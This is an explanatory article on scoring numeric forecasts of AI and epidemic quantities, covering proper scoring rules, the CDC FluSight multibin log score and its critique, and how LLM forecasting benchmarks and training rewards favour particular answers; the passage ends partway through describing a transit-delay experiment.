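# Scoring forecasts of AI quantities: tolerance bands, quantiles and proper scoring rules

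## Forecasts of numbers and what it means to score them honestly

People who follow artificial intelligence often forecast numbers, such as how much computation the largest training run will use, the date on which a machine will first pass some milestone, or how many incidents a database will log next year. A *scoring rule* is a formula that takes a forecast and the actual outcome and returns a numerical grade. Forecasting platforms use scoring rules to rank their members, statisticians use them to choose between models, and engineers train models to get better scores. But anyone who knows the formula in advance can work out which forecast would earn the best grade. A good formula makes this the forecast they actually believe, so that the platform doesn't end up with numbers that nobody believes.

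AI compute here means the arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications, FLOP for short). Epoch AI, in *Trends in AI*, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling about every five months. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks whether anyone will train a model with at least 10²⁷ operations before 1 June 2027. When the question opened, the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, had used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations, one doubling short of the threshold. The question is resolved by the developer's own statement or, if there is none, by Epoch AI's estimate, so the outcome may itself be an estimate.

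The forecasting platform Metaculus asks when someone will first devise, test and publicly announce a general AI system. About 1,900 forecasters have answered, and their combined forecast has stood at 8 November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036.

Public catalogues record incidents in which AI goes wrong. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that one of these catalogues, the AI Incident Database, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The obvious quantity to forecast is the next year's total. Good Judgment Open has already run a narrower question, *How many total AI incidents and hazards* (2026), which asked how many incidents and hazards in healthcare, drugs and biotechnology the OECD would report for February to May 2026. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, keeps its own tally, which showed 59 such incidents and hazards for the same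 four months of 2024 and 103 for those of 2025.

### Four ways to write a forecast down

The simplest forecast is a single number. For example, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which reports one round of its recurring expert survey, the median expert expects the world's very large data centres to have 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030. A reader can't tell from that number alone whether 70 gigawatts would be very surprising.

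To be of much use, an interval needs a probability as well as a lower and an upper end. The institute gives the 92 alongside International Energy Agency projections of 62 to 108 gigawatts. Without a probability on that range, nobody can say whether an outcome of 110 would be evidence against it or one of the occasional misses it allowed for. The same experts also forecast how much top AI companies would be worth per employee in 2026. The median expert gave a 25% chance to $13 million or less and another 25% to $21 million or more, so $13 million to $21 million is a 50% interval that can be checked.

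Forecasters can also report several *quantiles*. A quantile is the value below which the outcome falls with a given probability. In a 2026 round of the survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts forecast when the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gives a 25% chance of this happening by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. A *predictive distribution* spreads probability over every value the quantity might take.

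All four forms can be shown on one chart, with years along the bottom and the probability that the restriction has come by each year up the side. The curve starts near zero and never goes down. It passes 25% at 2028, 50% at 2030 and 75% at 2034, and it levels off below 100% if the forecaster thinks the restriction may never come. This curve is the *cumulative distribution*, usually written F, where F(x) is the probability that the outcome is x or less. Someone who reports only "2030" has given the median, where the curve crosses 50%. "2028 to 2034" is the middle half of the probability, three dated points are three quantiles, and the predictive distribution is the whole curve, which is steeper when the forecaster is more confident.

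Yes-or-no questions about a number fit into the same picture. Draw the curve for the size of the largest training run, and RAND's question is about its height at one place: the chance of a Yes is whatever probability remains above 10²⁷. Good Judgment Open makes several cuts. Its question on healthcare incidents had five ranges, and early on, when the crowd had only just moved off an even 20% for each, the forecast looked like this:

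| Incidents and hazards, February to May 2026 | Crowd's probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 75 | 0% | 0% |
| 75 to 104 | 7% | 7% |
| 105 to 134 | 72.5% | 79.5% |
| 135 to 164 | 18.5% | 98% |
| 165 or more | 2% | 100% |

The running total of the probabilities assigned to the ranges gives the cumulative distribution, but only at the boundaries between ranges. The question writer chooses how narrow to make the ranges. Good Judgment Open's *As of 18 December 2026, how powerful will the largest announced frontier* (2025) uses six ranges for the planned power of the biggest US data centre, from under 3,000 megawatts to 6,000 or more.

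### Proper scoring rules

Write Q for the distribution a forecaster believes, P for the one they report, y for the outcome, and S(P, y) for the score, and treat the score as a penalty, so that lower is better. Nobody knows y when the forecast is due. The best a forecaster can do is to work out the average penalty they expect from reporting P, given that they believe Q. Call that average S(P, Q). As Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define it, a scoring rule is *proper* if

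S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and every Q.

The inequality means that no report has a lower expected penalty than the honest one. The rule is *strictly proper* if the two sides are equal only when P = Q, so that every other report has a higher expected penalty.

The word "strictly" matters because a rule that gives every forecast a score of zero is proper but useless. A rule that scores only the median can also be proper, but it gives the forecaster no reason to either lie or think about the rest of the distribution.

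It is easy to write down a reasonable-looking rule that fails the test. Suppose the score is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened, with higher scores better this time, so 80% on a Yes that comes true scores 0.8. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* applies this rule to the question of whether a fair die will land on six. The forecaster believes the probability is 1/6, or about 17%. Reporting that belief scores 0.83 on the other five faces and 0.17 on a six, which averages 0.72. Reporting 5% scores 0.95 and 0.05 respectively, which averages 0.80. So a forecaster who knows the die is fair gets a better average score by reporting a probability lower than the one they believe.

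Reporting 5% is dishonest, and it still doesn't maximize the expected score. If a forecaster believes the probability is q and reports p, the expected score is qp + (1 − q)(1 − p). This is a straight line in p with slope 2q − 1, so unless q is 50%, it is highest at one end. The best report is therefore 0% for any belief below 50% and 100% for any belief above 50%.

The cure is to bend the line so that it peaks at the belief. The *log score* does it by taking the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The *Brier score* is a penalty, the squared gap between p and the outcome, where a Yes counts as 1 and a No as 0. Multiply out the expected Brier score and it comes to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster's report has no effect on q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q. That is a complete proof that the Brier score is strictly proper for yes-or-no questions. For the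 die, the expected scores are:

| Probability reported for a six | Probability given to the result (higher is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.83 | minus infinity | 0.167 |
| 5% | 0.80 | −0.54 | 0.153 |
| 17% (the belief) | 0.72 | −0.45 | 0.139 |
| 30% | 0.63 | −0.50 | 0.157 |

(Metaculus prints −0.51 for the log score of the 30% report, because its table has −0.37 for the logarithm of 0.7, which is nearer −0.36. The ranking is the same.)

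Forecasts of numbers have the same problem. Suppose a forecaster believes exactly what the Good Judgment Open crowd reported about healthcare incidents, and the score is the probability given to the range that comes up. The forecaster can expect a score of 0.57 for reporting honestly, but 0.725 for putting 100% on "105 to 134". The score therefore rewards the forecaster for leaving out a 27.5% chance that the number falls outside that range, which is probably what a hospital or an insurer most wanted to know. Counting a forecast as right whenever it is close enough to the outcome, or within a "tolerance band", has much the same weakness.

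In the literature on scoring, *hedging* means reporting something other than what you believe in order to get a better expected score. The term can mislead newcomers, because in ordinary speech hedging means being vague to stay safe. The die forecaster who says 5% is hedging by reporting more confidence than they have. Under other rules, forecasters can improve their expected score by giving intervals far wider than they think necessary or, in some cases, by shifting the whole forecast to one side.

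Meteorologists were the first to face this problem. In Waghmare and Ziegel's account, Brier introduced the quadratic score in 1950 as a rule that forecasters could not game by reporting dishonestly, and the logarithmic score goes back to Good in 1952. John McCarthy gave the first clear statement of propriety in 1956, and Savage made proper scoring rules a foundation for the theory of subjective probability in 1971. Matheson and Winkler introduced the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the whole cumulative curve with the outcome, in 1976. In 2007 Gneiting and Raftery completed a general description of which rules are proper. Their paper treats higher scores as better, unlike most of the recent literature, so readers have to check which direction each paper uses.

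### Calibration, sharpness and how to fake coverage

A score measures how well a forecaster did but doesn't show what they got wrong, so people also look at calibration and sharpness separately. *Calibration* is how closely the stated probabilities match how often things happen. A calibrated forecaster's 50% intervals contain the outcome about half the time, and their 90% intervals about nine times in ten. *Sharpness* is how concentrated the forecasts are. It can be measured before the outcome is known because it depends only on the forecasts, so a very sharp forecast can still be badly wrong.

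The standard check on calibration takes the height of each forecast's cumulative curve at the value that occurred, which is called the *probability integral transform*. If the healthcare count had been 134, for example, the height on the crowd's curve would have been 0.795. If the forecasts are calibrated, the heights fall in each tenth of the scale from 0 to 1 about equally often, so their histogram is roughly flat. When the forecasts are too narrow, too many outcomes fall in the tails and the histogram is U-shaped. Forecasts that are too wide produce a hump in the middle, and forecasts that are too low produce a pile on the right.

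The OECD's monthly tallies for healthcare are a small example of that pile-up. They were 9, 15, 17 and 18 from February to May 2024, and 18, 26, 27 and 32 in the same months of 2025. If someone had used the spread of the first four numbers as the forecast for each of the later months, every outcome would have been at or above the top of the forecast, and the histogram would have been a single bar at the far right.

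Four outcomes are too few for a useful histogram, though, and outcomes for AI quantities arrive slowly. A yearly count produces only one outcome a year. The Metaculus question *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021) stopped taking forecasts in March 2025 and is not due to resolve until the end of 2030.

A forecaster can produce a flat histogram without being knowledgeable. If the distribution of outcomes stayed the same over time, someone who read no news and reported the same historical spread every month would produce one.

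Coverage, the share of intervals that contain the outcome, is even easier to get right without knowing anything. Suppose a contest asks for ten 90% intervals on incident counts and rewards whoever comes closest to 90% coverage. A contestant can guarantee exactly 90% by submitting "zero to infinity" nine times and an impossible interval, such as minus two to minus one, once. The contestant doesn't believe that any of these intervals has a 90% chance of containing the outcome. An honest contestant with perfectly calibrated intervals and independent outcomes gets exactly nine hits only about 39% of the time. If the first nine intervals all hit, even the honest contestant does best by missing the tenth on purpose.

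Reporting the average width next to the coverage would expose forecasters who reach their coverage with very wide intervals, but someone would still have to decide how much extra width a hit is worth. The interval score sets this trade-off by penalizing both width and misses in a single number. Proper scores in general reward calibration and sharpness together, as the Brier formula shows. The term (p − q)² penalizes reporting a probability p that differs from the forecaster's belief q. The term q(1 − q) falls as the forecaster learns more, from 0.25 for someone who can only say 50% to 0.09 for someone with good grounds for 90%.

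The choice among proper rules matters. Propriety concerns how a person's honest report scores against a dishonest one from the same person. It doesn't settle which of two imperfect forecasters is better, and Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules can rank them differently even with unlimited data. Whoever runs the contest has to decide which errors matter most for its purpose and pick the rule accordingly.

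## The US influenza challenge and its tolerance-band score

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has held an influenza forecasting contest, FluSight, every season since 2013/14 except 2020/21, when, according to CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, there was little influenza activity. For several seasons, up to 2018/19, FluSight gave forecasters credit for the probability they assigned to values near the outcome as well as to the outcome itself.

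Because most influenza cases never reach a laboratory, teams forecast the percentage of visits to outpatient clinics that were for influenza-like illness. *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* (Brooks, Farrow and colleagues, 2018) defines this illness as a fever of 37.8°C with a cough or sore throat and no known cause other than influenza. Every week of the season, each team forecast seven quantities for the whole country and for each of ten regions. Four were the illness percentages for the next four weeks. The other three were the week the season would start (the first of at least three weeks in a row above the CDC's baseline), the week it would peak, and the percentage at the peak.

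For each quantity the team filled in a histogram. From 2016/17 the illness percentages had bins a tenth of a percentage point wide, running up to 13%, with one more bin for anything higher. The start and the peak had one bin per week. An ordinary log score would take the logarithm of the probability in the bin that came up. FluSight used the *multibin log score*, which first adds in the bins on either side:

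score = log(p₍y−d₎ + … + p₍y₎ + … + p₍y+d₎)

Here p₍y₎ is the probability assigned to the bin containing the observed value, d is the number of neighbouring bins counted on each side, and higher scores are better. For the illness percentages, d was 5, so the band extended half a percentage point on each side. For the weeks, d was 1.

CDC's *Forecast Evaluation* gives an example in which a team assigns a probability of 20% to the season starting in week 44, 30% to week 45 and 10% to week 46, and the season starts in week 45. The score is the natural logarithm of the sum of the three probabilities, 0.6, which is −0.51. The ordinary log score would be the natural logarithm of 0.3, which is −1.20.

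The band was even wider in 2015/16. The illness bins were then half a point wide, and the scoring formula in McGowan, Biggerstaff and colleagues (2019), *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States*, adds one neighbouring bin on each side, so a forecast earned credit across 1.5 points.

The organisers designed the score in consultation with the participants and, Brooks and colleagues report, set the margin at an error too small to have much effect on policymakers' decisions. A health department deciding whether to open more beds will probably do the same thing at 2.4% as at 2.6%. In a 2019 comparison of several years of FluSight forecasts, Nicholas Reich and colleagues said the score measured "accuracy of practical significance".

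CDC usually publishes its first estimate for a week on the following Friday and then revises it as late reports come in from clinics. The contest scored forecasts against the figures as they stood in week 28, in July. Because the bins are only a tenth of a percentage point wide, a small revision can move the outcome into the next bin, which could change a team's ordinary log score a good deal. The multibin score is much less sensitive to these revisions.

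The score is also easy to explain. Exponentiating a team's average score gives the probability the team typically placed within the margin of error (strictly, the geometric average). An average of −0.51 means about 60%.

### Why the best report is sharper than the belief

Johannes Bracher, a biostatistician then at the University of Zurich, objected to the score in a 2019 letter to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Bracher (2021), *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score used in the FluSight competitions*, gives the full argument, which depends on rewriting the score as an ordinary log score.

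Take any forecast and blur it, by replacing the probability in each bin with the average of that bin and its d neighbours on each side:

blurred p₍t₎ = (p₍t−d₎ + … + p₍t+d₎) / (2d + 1)

The sum in brackets is exactly what the multibin score takes the logarithm of when bin t comes up. So the multibin score is the logarithm of (2d + 1) times the blurred probability, and the logarithm of a product is a sum:

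multibin log score of the forecast = ordinary log score of the blurred forecast + log(2d + 1)

The last term is 1.10 for the weeks and 2.40 for the illness percentages, whatever the team submits, so it can't affect which report is best. (The blurred probabilities have to add up to one, so the proof assumes that the d bins at each end are empty. Adding empty bins takes care of that.)

The ordinary log score is strictly proper, but here it is applied to the blurred forecast. A forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by submitting a forecast that, once blurred, matches their belief. If they submit the belief itself, the blurring makes it too wide and lowers their expected score.

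Sometimes an exact solution exists, and the forecaster can find it by working through the bins one at a time. Otherwise a computer can search for the report with the highest expected score. This is the report whose blurred version is closest to the forecaster's belief, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. That divergence is the expected log score a forecaster loses by reporting one distribution while believing another.

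The blurring determines how much sharper the best report is than the forecaster's belief. Averaging over 2d + 1 bins adds d(d + 1)/3 to a distribution's variance, so an exact solution must have that much less variance than the belief. For the illness percentages, the difference is 10 squared bins. If a forecaster's honest distribution is bell-shaped with a standard deviation of half a point, or 5 bins, its variance is 25. The best bell-shaped report then has a variance of about 15 and a standard deviation of about 0.4 points.

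Bracher's simplest example concerns the peak week. A forecaster is sure that the peak will come in week 3, 4 or 5 and thinks the three equally likely. Suppose they report this honestly. If the peak comes in week 4, the band around it covers all three weeks and the score is log(1) = 0. If it comes in week 3 or 5, the band covers only two of the three, and the score is log(2/3) = −0.405. The expected score is −0.270. If they instead claim to be certain of week 4, they score 0 in all three cases, because the band always includes week 4. The false report therefore scores the same as the honest one if the peak comes in week 4 and better if it comes in week 3 or 5. Under the ordinary log score, the false report would have a two-in-three chance of scoring minus infinity.

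The best report can also put the most probability on a different week from the one the forecaster thinks most likely. In another of Bracher's examples, the forecaster thinks week 2 is the most likely, with a tail of later weeks, but the best report puts about 91% on week 3, about 9% on week 5 and nothing on any other week.

| Peak week | Forecaster's belief | Probability counted if they report honestly | Probability counted under the best report |
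|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 80% | 91% |
| 3 | 20% | 92.5% | 91% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 37.5% | 100% |
| 5 | 5% | 20% | 9% |
| 6 | 2.5% | 7.5% | 9% |
| **Expected score** | | **−0.417** | **−0.256** |

Probability placed on week 3 counts if the peak comes in week 2, 3 or 4, which the forecaster thinks is 92.5% likely. Probability placed on week 2 counts only if the peak comes in week 1, 2 or 3, and nobody expects it in week 1. The forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by giving week 2 no chance of being the peak, although they think it has a 60% chance. Anyone who used the forecast to time a vaccination campaign would plan for the wrong week.

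### The test on the Los Alamos forecasts

To test whether this mattered in practice, Bracher used the national forecasts that a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory submitted in 2016/17. The team's statistical model had done very well over several seasons. Bracher treated each submitted histogram as the team's true belief and computed the report with the highest expected multibin score under that belief. These altered reports contained no new information about influenza. Bracher then scored both versions against what happened.

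The altered forecasts scored better on all seven quantities. The right-hand column below undoes the logarithm, to give the typical probability within the band.

| Quantity | Original score | Altered score | Typical probability within the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness percentage, 1 week ahead | −0.30 | −0.19 | 74% → 83% |
| 2 weeks ahead | −0.81 | −0.75 | 44% → 47% |
| 3 weeks ahead | −0.85 | −0.78 | 43% → 46% |
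| 4 weeks ahead | −0.89 | −0.84 | 41% → 43% |
| Week the season starts | −0.39 | −0.33 | 68% → 72% |
| Peak week | −0.48 | −0.43 | 62% → 65% |
| Percentage at the peak | −0.62 | −0.59 | 54% → 55% |

The proof guarantees a better score only in expectation, and only if the forecaster's belief is right. If the Los Alamos model had been badly overconfident, sharpening its forecasts further could have lowered its score. The trick worked on every quantity partly because the model's forecasts were good enough to sharpen. The results also come from one team in one season, and the seven aren't independent, since they all depend on the same epidemic. Still, the gain for forecasts one week ahead is large for a change that a short program can make without using any influenza data.

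The altered forecasts would have been close to useless to a health department. Those for the illness percentage were separate spikes with zero probability between them. Bracher explains the gaps with a smaller example. A forecaster believes week 4 has a one-in-three chance of being the peak and weeks 2, 3, 5 and 6 have a one-in-six chance each. The forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting 50% on week 3, 50% on week 5 and zero on week 4, the most likely week. If the peak falls in week 4, the forecast still gets full credit, because the score also counts the probability on the weeks either side. The illness percentage score counts five neighbours on each side, which allows much wider gaps. One altered forecast for the start of the season also put its highest probability a week away from where the Los Alamos team had.

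Bracher strongly doubted that any team had gamed the score on purpose, and was more concerned that a team might do it without noticing. Modellers commonly choose a model's settings by cross-validation, which means trying several settings, forecasting past seasons that the model hasn't seen, and keeping the setting that scores best. Suppose one setting controls the width of the forecasts, and the correct standard deviation is 0.5 points, as in the earlier calculation. Tuning on the multibin score would tend to select a value near 0.4 instead, and the model's 90% intervals would then contain the outcome only about 80% of the time.

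### The reply, and what it leaves open

Reich and seven co-authors, including Dave Osthus, the lead author of the paper describing the Los Alamos method, answered Bracher's letter in the same journal with "Scoring probabilistic forecasts to maximize public health interpretability". Interpretability is a serious concern because CDC ran the contest so that health officials would use the forecasts, and an official can understand "this team usually gave 74% probability to the range within half a point of the correct value" without a course in statistics. The group's comparison of FluSight forecasts, which Bracher was criticising, had already mentioned that the score was improper.

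They could also cite evidence that forecasters had not exploited the score. Later in 2019, Reich and colleagues wrote in *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts for seasonal influenza in the U.S.* that nobody in the FluSight Network, a group of teams that pooled their models, had modified forecasts to exploit it, and that most of the individual models had been tuned to the ordinary log score. In the 2015/16 contest, CDC ranked Brooks and colleagues' system the most accurate of fourteen submissions on the multibin score alone, yet the team had used the ordinary log score to weight its models, partly because it is proper. If an improper score does damage by tempting people to misreport, and these forecasters didn't misreport, then the damage in these seasons was probably small.

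That defends the forecasters well, but the score less well. The network says it tuned its *combined* forecasts to the multibin score. Reweighting honest forecasts can't produce spikes that none of them contains, but it can give too much weight to the narrowest ones, which is a mild form of the accident Bracher described. An organiser who looked at the submissions would notice spikes but would struggle to notice a forecast that was 20% too narrow.

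Even when all forecasters report what they believe, the score can rank an overconfident forecaster above a better-informed one. Suppose the forecaster in the earlier example is right that weeks 3, 4 and 5 are equally likely, while a rival sincerely believes that the peak is certain to come in week 4. The rival scores 0 every year and ranks first, because the better-informed forecaster averages −0.270.

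The organisers could have kept a tolerance and had a proper score by fixing the bands in advance. They could have applied the ordinary log score to bins running from 2.0% to 2.5%, from 2.5% to 3.0% and so on. Small differences within a bin wouldn't matter, and forecasters would get the best expected score by reporting their honest probabilities for the bins. The multibin score is improper because its band moves with the outcome, so the same probability counts towards as many as eleven different outcomes. But the moving band has the advantage of avoiding the sharp edges that fixed bands create. With fixed bands, a forecast concentrated at 2.45% gets no credit when the final figure is 2.55%, and a late revision from 2.49% to 2.51% can turn a good score into a terrible one.

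A compromise is to use an improper score to explain results afterwards but not to decide who wins. A health official could read how much probability each team placed within half a point of the outcome, while a proper score determined the ranking. Bracher similarly recommends evaluating forecasts with a proper score, such as the ordinary log score, and reporting more interpretable measures as a supplement.

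The arrangement depends on the teams having nothing to gain from the supplementary number. This is easy to ensure in a one-off study, because the forecasts are already in when someone computes it. But FluSight runs every year, so if CDC's report led with that number, or if funders and journalists quoted it, teams would have a reason to tune next season's models to it, whatever the official rules were. Even when every team is honest, the number favours overconfident forecasts and could lead a reader to choose the wrong team, so it is safer for describing how one forecast did than for ranking teams.

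### The new rule and its floor at minus ten

From the 2019/20 season, the CDC scored forecasts using only the probability assigned to the bin that contained the observed value. Turtle, Riley and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units*, attribute the change to Bracher's work and the response to it. The two sides also wrote a paper together, *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, including Reich, 2021). In it, they acknowledge that the multibin score was easier for practitioners to interpret and list its impropriety as the disadvantage.

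The new rule still wasn't quite proper because, as Bracher and colleagues point out, cutting off low scores makes a rule improper. FluSight had long set a minimum score, and it kept the minimum after dropping the band, because a single score of minus infinity, for giving zero probability to what happened, would make a whole season's average minus infinity. *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno* (Osthus, 2022) gives the formula as the larger of −10 and log(p).

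The floor of −10 can reward forecasters for ignoring unlikely outcomes, because it limits the penalty when those outcomes occur. The natural logarithm reaches −10 at a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Below that, a small probability scores the same as zero, so a forecaster does better to report zero and move the probability to bins where it can raise the score. The same can be true of probabilities slightly above that level. For example, a forecaster might think there is a 1% chance of an exceptionally bad season and spread it evenly over 100 high bins, at 1 in 10,000 each. If one of those bins comes up, the honest report scores −9.21 and a report of zero scores −10. Reporting zero therefore loses 0.79 points one time in a hundred, an expected loss of 0.0079. Moving the 1% onto the other bins in proportion raises the score by 0.01005 in the remaining 99% of cases, an expected gain of 0.0099.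 The forecaster's expected score is therefore 0.002 higher if they give the bad season zero probability.

That reward is tiny compared with the 0.03 to 0.11 that Bracher's alterations earned under the multibin score, and few teams would pursue it. But it discourages warnings of an exceptionally bad season, which are the warnings a health service most needs.

CDC's page gives −10 to missing forecasts and to forecasts that put zero probability on the outcome, but doesn't mention raising other low scores to −10. Taken literally, this rule would be worse than the formula Osthus gives, because a team that gave the outcome a 1 in 100,000 chance would score −11.5, lower than the −10 for a team that called it impossible.

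A lower floor would reduce the problem but not remove it. Another solution is to use a score that stays finite without a floor even when a forecast misses completely, such as the CRPS or the interval scores that epidemic forecasters adopted next. According to *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (2026), FluSight has used an interval score since 2021/22, when it began to forecast hospital admissions.

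## Language models that answer with a single number

FluSight teams filled in a whole histogram for every quantity, but some benchmarks that test language models on future events accept only one number. A live benchmark tests models on events that haven't happened yet, so that they can't have memorised the answers, and scores their forecasts afterwards.

### How the benchmarks score a number

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, describe a live benchmark with up to 50 questions a day, of which up to 20 ask for a number. One asked for the price of a type of Chinese pig, in yuan per kilogram, on 29 April 2026. The prompt requires a plain number at the end, without units or commas, and forbids the model to reply that it can't predict the future. The answer then earns

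score = max(0, 1 − ((answer − outcome) / 3σ)²)

Higher scores are better. Here σ is the standard deviation of eight consecutive values of the quantity, which measures how much it has fluctuated recently. The full formula adds a tiny constant to 3σ so that the sum is never zero. If σ for the pig price is 0.2 yuan, an exact answer scores 1, an answer off by 0.3 yuan scores 0.75, and an answer off by 0.6 yuan or more scores 0.

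Dividing by σ makes scores for steady and volatile quantities more comparable. But the last of the eight values is the outcome, so nobody knows the width of the window in advance, and a surprising outcome widens it. If a quantity has the same value seven times in a row and then jumps, a forecast of "no change" scores 0.11 however large the jump is.

Over four days, six leading models with web search averaged between 5 and 19 out of 100 on the numeric questions. Han and colleagues give these questions a quarter of the overall score. In *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents*, Wei, Gao and colleagues (2026) use the same formula but weight all questions equally. Of their 216 questions, 101 were numeric, so the formula determined nearly half of their overall score. They also tested their system on FutureX, a weekly live benchmark with four levels of difficulty. Its two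 hardest levels consist of open-ended questions and carry 70% of the overall score.

FinForesight, a financial benchmark from Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FinForesight*, includes questions about company figures that haven't been published yet. It scores them by relative error, the size of the miss as a share of the outcome:

score = 1 − |answer − outcome| / |outcome|, but never below −1

Higher scores are again better. In one example, the model had to forecast the revenue of the Chinese property developer Vanke for the fourth quarter of 2025. It repeated the second-quarter figure of 67.3 billion yuan. The actual revenue was 72.0 billion, so the answer was 6.5% too low and scored 0.93. As a supplementary measure, the benchmark also reports the share of answers within 10% of the outcome, which would include this one.

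FinForesight mostly uses past questions and restricts search to what was public at the time, but a model can still score well on those questions by remembering the answers. With one research tool, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.9997 on Chinese company figures from before its training data ended and 0.57 on later ones.

### The answer each score rewards

The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines a single-number forecast as a summary of the forecaster's predictive distribution. The mean, the median and the most likely value are all reasonable summaries, and the scoring rule determines which one has the best expected score. The statistician Tilmann Gneiting set out the theory in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2011).

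Under squared error, the expected penalty for an answer x is the variance of the forecaster's belief plus (x − mean)². The variance doesn't depend on x, so the best answer is the mean.

Under absolute error, raising the answer by one point reduces the error by a point if the outcome is higher and adds a point if it is lower. Raising the answer therefore lowers the expected error as long as the outcome is more likely to be above the answer than below it. The best answer is the median, where the outcome is equally likely to be above or below.

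If an answer counts as right whenever it falls within a tolerance band, the expected score is the probability the forecaster gives to that band. The best answer is the centre of whichever band of that width holds the most probability. As the band gets narrower, the best answer approaches the most likely value.

FutureWorld's formula uses squared error when the outcome falls within a window and gives a score of zero when it falls outside, however far away it is. The best answer is therefore the mean of the outcomes that fall within its window.

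These answers can be far apart. Suppose someone has to forecast the top score on an AI benchmark at the end of the year, and the current record is 50. They think there is a 40% chance that nobody releases a better model and the record stays at 50, and a 60% chance that somebody does, in which case all scores from 70 to 90 are equally likely. The table shows what they can expect from four answers, assuming that FutureWorld's window is 15 points. The best result in each column is in bold.

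| Answer | Chance of being within 2 points (higher is better) | FutureWorld's formula (higher is better) | Absolute error (lower is better) | Squared error (lower is better) | Relative error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | **40%** | 0.40 | 18.0 | 560 | **22.3%** |
| 68 (the mean) | 0% | 0.24 | 14.4 | **236** | 23.1% |
| 73.3 (the median) | 12% | 0.40 | **13.7** | 264 | 23.8% |
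| 80 | 12% | **0.51** | 15.0 | 380 | 27.8% |

The forecaster's belief is the same in every row, but a reader would take an answer of 50 to mean that the forecaster expects no progress and an answer of 80 to mean that the forecaster expects a big jump. The best answer under squared error is 68, a score the forecaster is certain won't occur.

The best answer also depends on the width of the band. It is 50 with a band of 2 points either side, but once the band reaches 7 points either side, it can capture more than 40% of the probability in the upper group, and the best answer moves to around 80. The best answer would also differ between FinForesight's two measures, at 50 for relative error and 81 for the share within 10%.

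(With a real FutureWorld question the window wouldn't stay at 15. If the previous seven readings had all been exactly 50, the window would grow with the size of the jump, and the best answer would be about 78.)

This example could fairly be called contrived, because the mean, the median and the centre of the likeliest band are all the same number when a belief is symmetric with a single peak. Beliefs about tomorrow's pig price are probably like that, so the choice of score may make little difference to many of FutureWorld's questions. The three numbers can differ for quantities that have a long tail on one side or depend on whether somebody releases a new model.

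### Why relative error rewards low answers

Relative error also penalizes a high answer more than a low answer that is wrong by the same factor. If the outcome is 100 and the answer is 50, the relative error is 50% and FinForesight's score is 0.5. If the outcome is 50 and the answer is 100, the relative error is 100% and the score is 0. An answer of zero always scores 0, while any answer more than double the outcome scores below 0.

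To see how strong the pull is, suppose a forecaster thinks a start-up's revenue next year is equally likely to be above or below $100 million, with about a two-in-three chance of falling between $37 million and $272 million. This belief is *lognormal*, meaning that it is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, and it has a standard deviation of 1 on that scale.

Relative error is absolute error divided by the outcome, so the best answer is still a median, but one taken after dividing each outcome's probability by the outcome. A revenue of $50 million then counts four times as much, relative to its probability, as a revenue of $200 million. For a lognormal belief, this reweighting shifts the distribution down the logarithmic scale by the square of its standard deviation on that scale. Here that divides the median by e (about 2.718), so the best answer is about $37 million, although the forecaster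 thinks there is an 84% chance that revenue will be higher.

FinForesight's floor of −1 reduces this effect by limiting the penalty once an answer is more than three times the outcome. Even with the floor, the best answer is about $47 million, which the forecaster thinks has a 77% chance of being too low. The benchmark's supplementary score, the share of answers within 10% of the outcome, would favor an answer of about $100 million. A model that learned to do well on the main score would therefore tend to do worse on the supplementary one.

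The pull grows with the forecaster's uncertainty. If the standard deviation is 0.1 rather than 1, as it might be for next quarter's revenue at a large, stable company, the best answer is $99 million instead of $100 million, which is a negligible difference. But for quantities that a forecaster could easily misjudge by a factor of two or three, a benchmark that scores relative error would favour models that forecast too little growth.

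### The New York transit experiment

Developers can train a language model directly on a forecasting score, whereas people have to work out how to exploit the score or tune to it by accident, as Bracher feared the influenza modellers might. Fang, Zha and Di (2025) took this direct approach with delays on New York's subways and buses in *Do Math-Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?*

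The data are 21,092 incidents since April 2020. The model reads an alert, such as one about a signal problem near Brooklyn Bridge, and predicts how many minutes the disruption will last in total. The durations are very skewed, with a median of 13 minutes, a mean of 43 minutes and a maximum of more than two and a half days. They are also somewhat noisy, because the researchers used a language model to identify the alert that announced the end of each incident. They dropped incidents that had no such alert.

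Fang and colleagues trained four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning. The model writes eight answers to each alert, each answer earns a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. The study compared three rewards:

- **Absolute error:** minus the number of minutes by which the answer is wrong.
- **Hit or miss:** 1 if the answer is within a tolerance of the outcome, and 0 otherwise.
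- **Shaped tolerance:** 1 − (error / tolerance)^α, but never below 0. An exact answer earns 1, and a near miss earns part of that.

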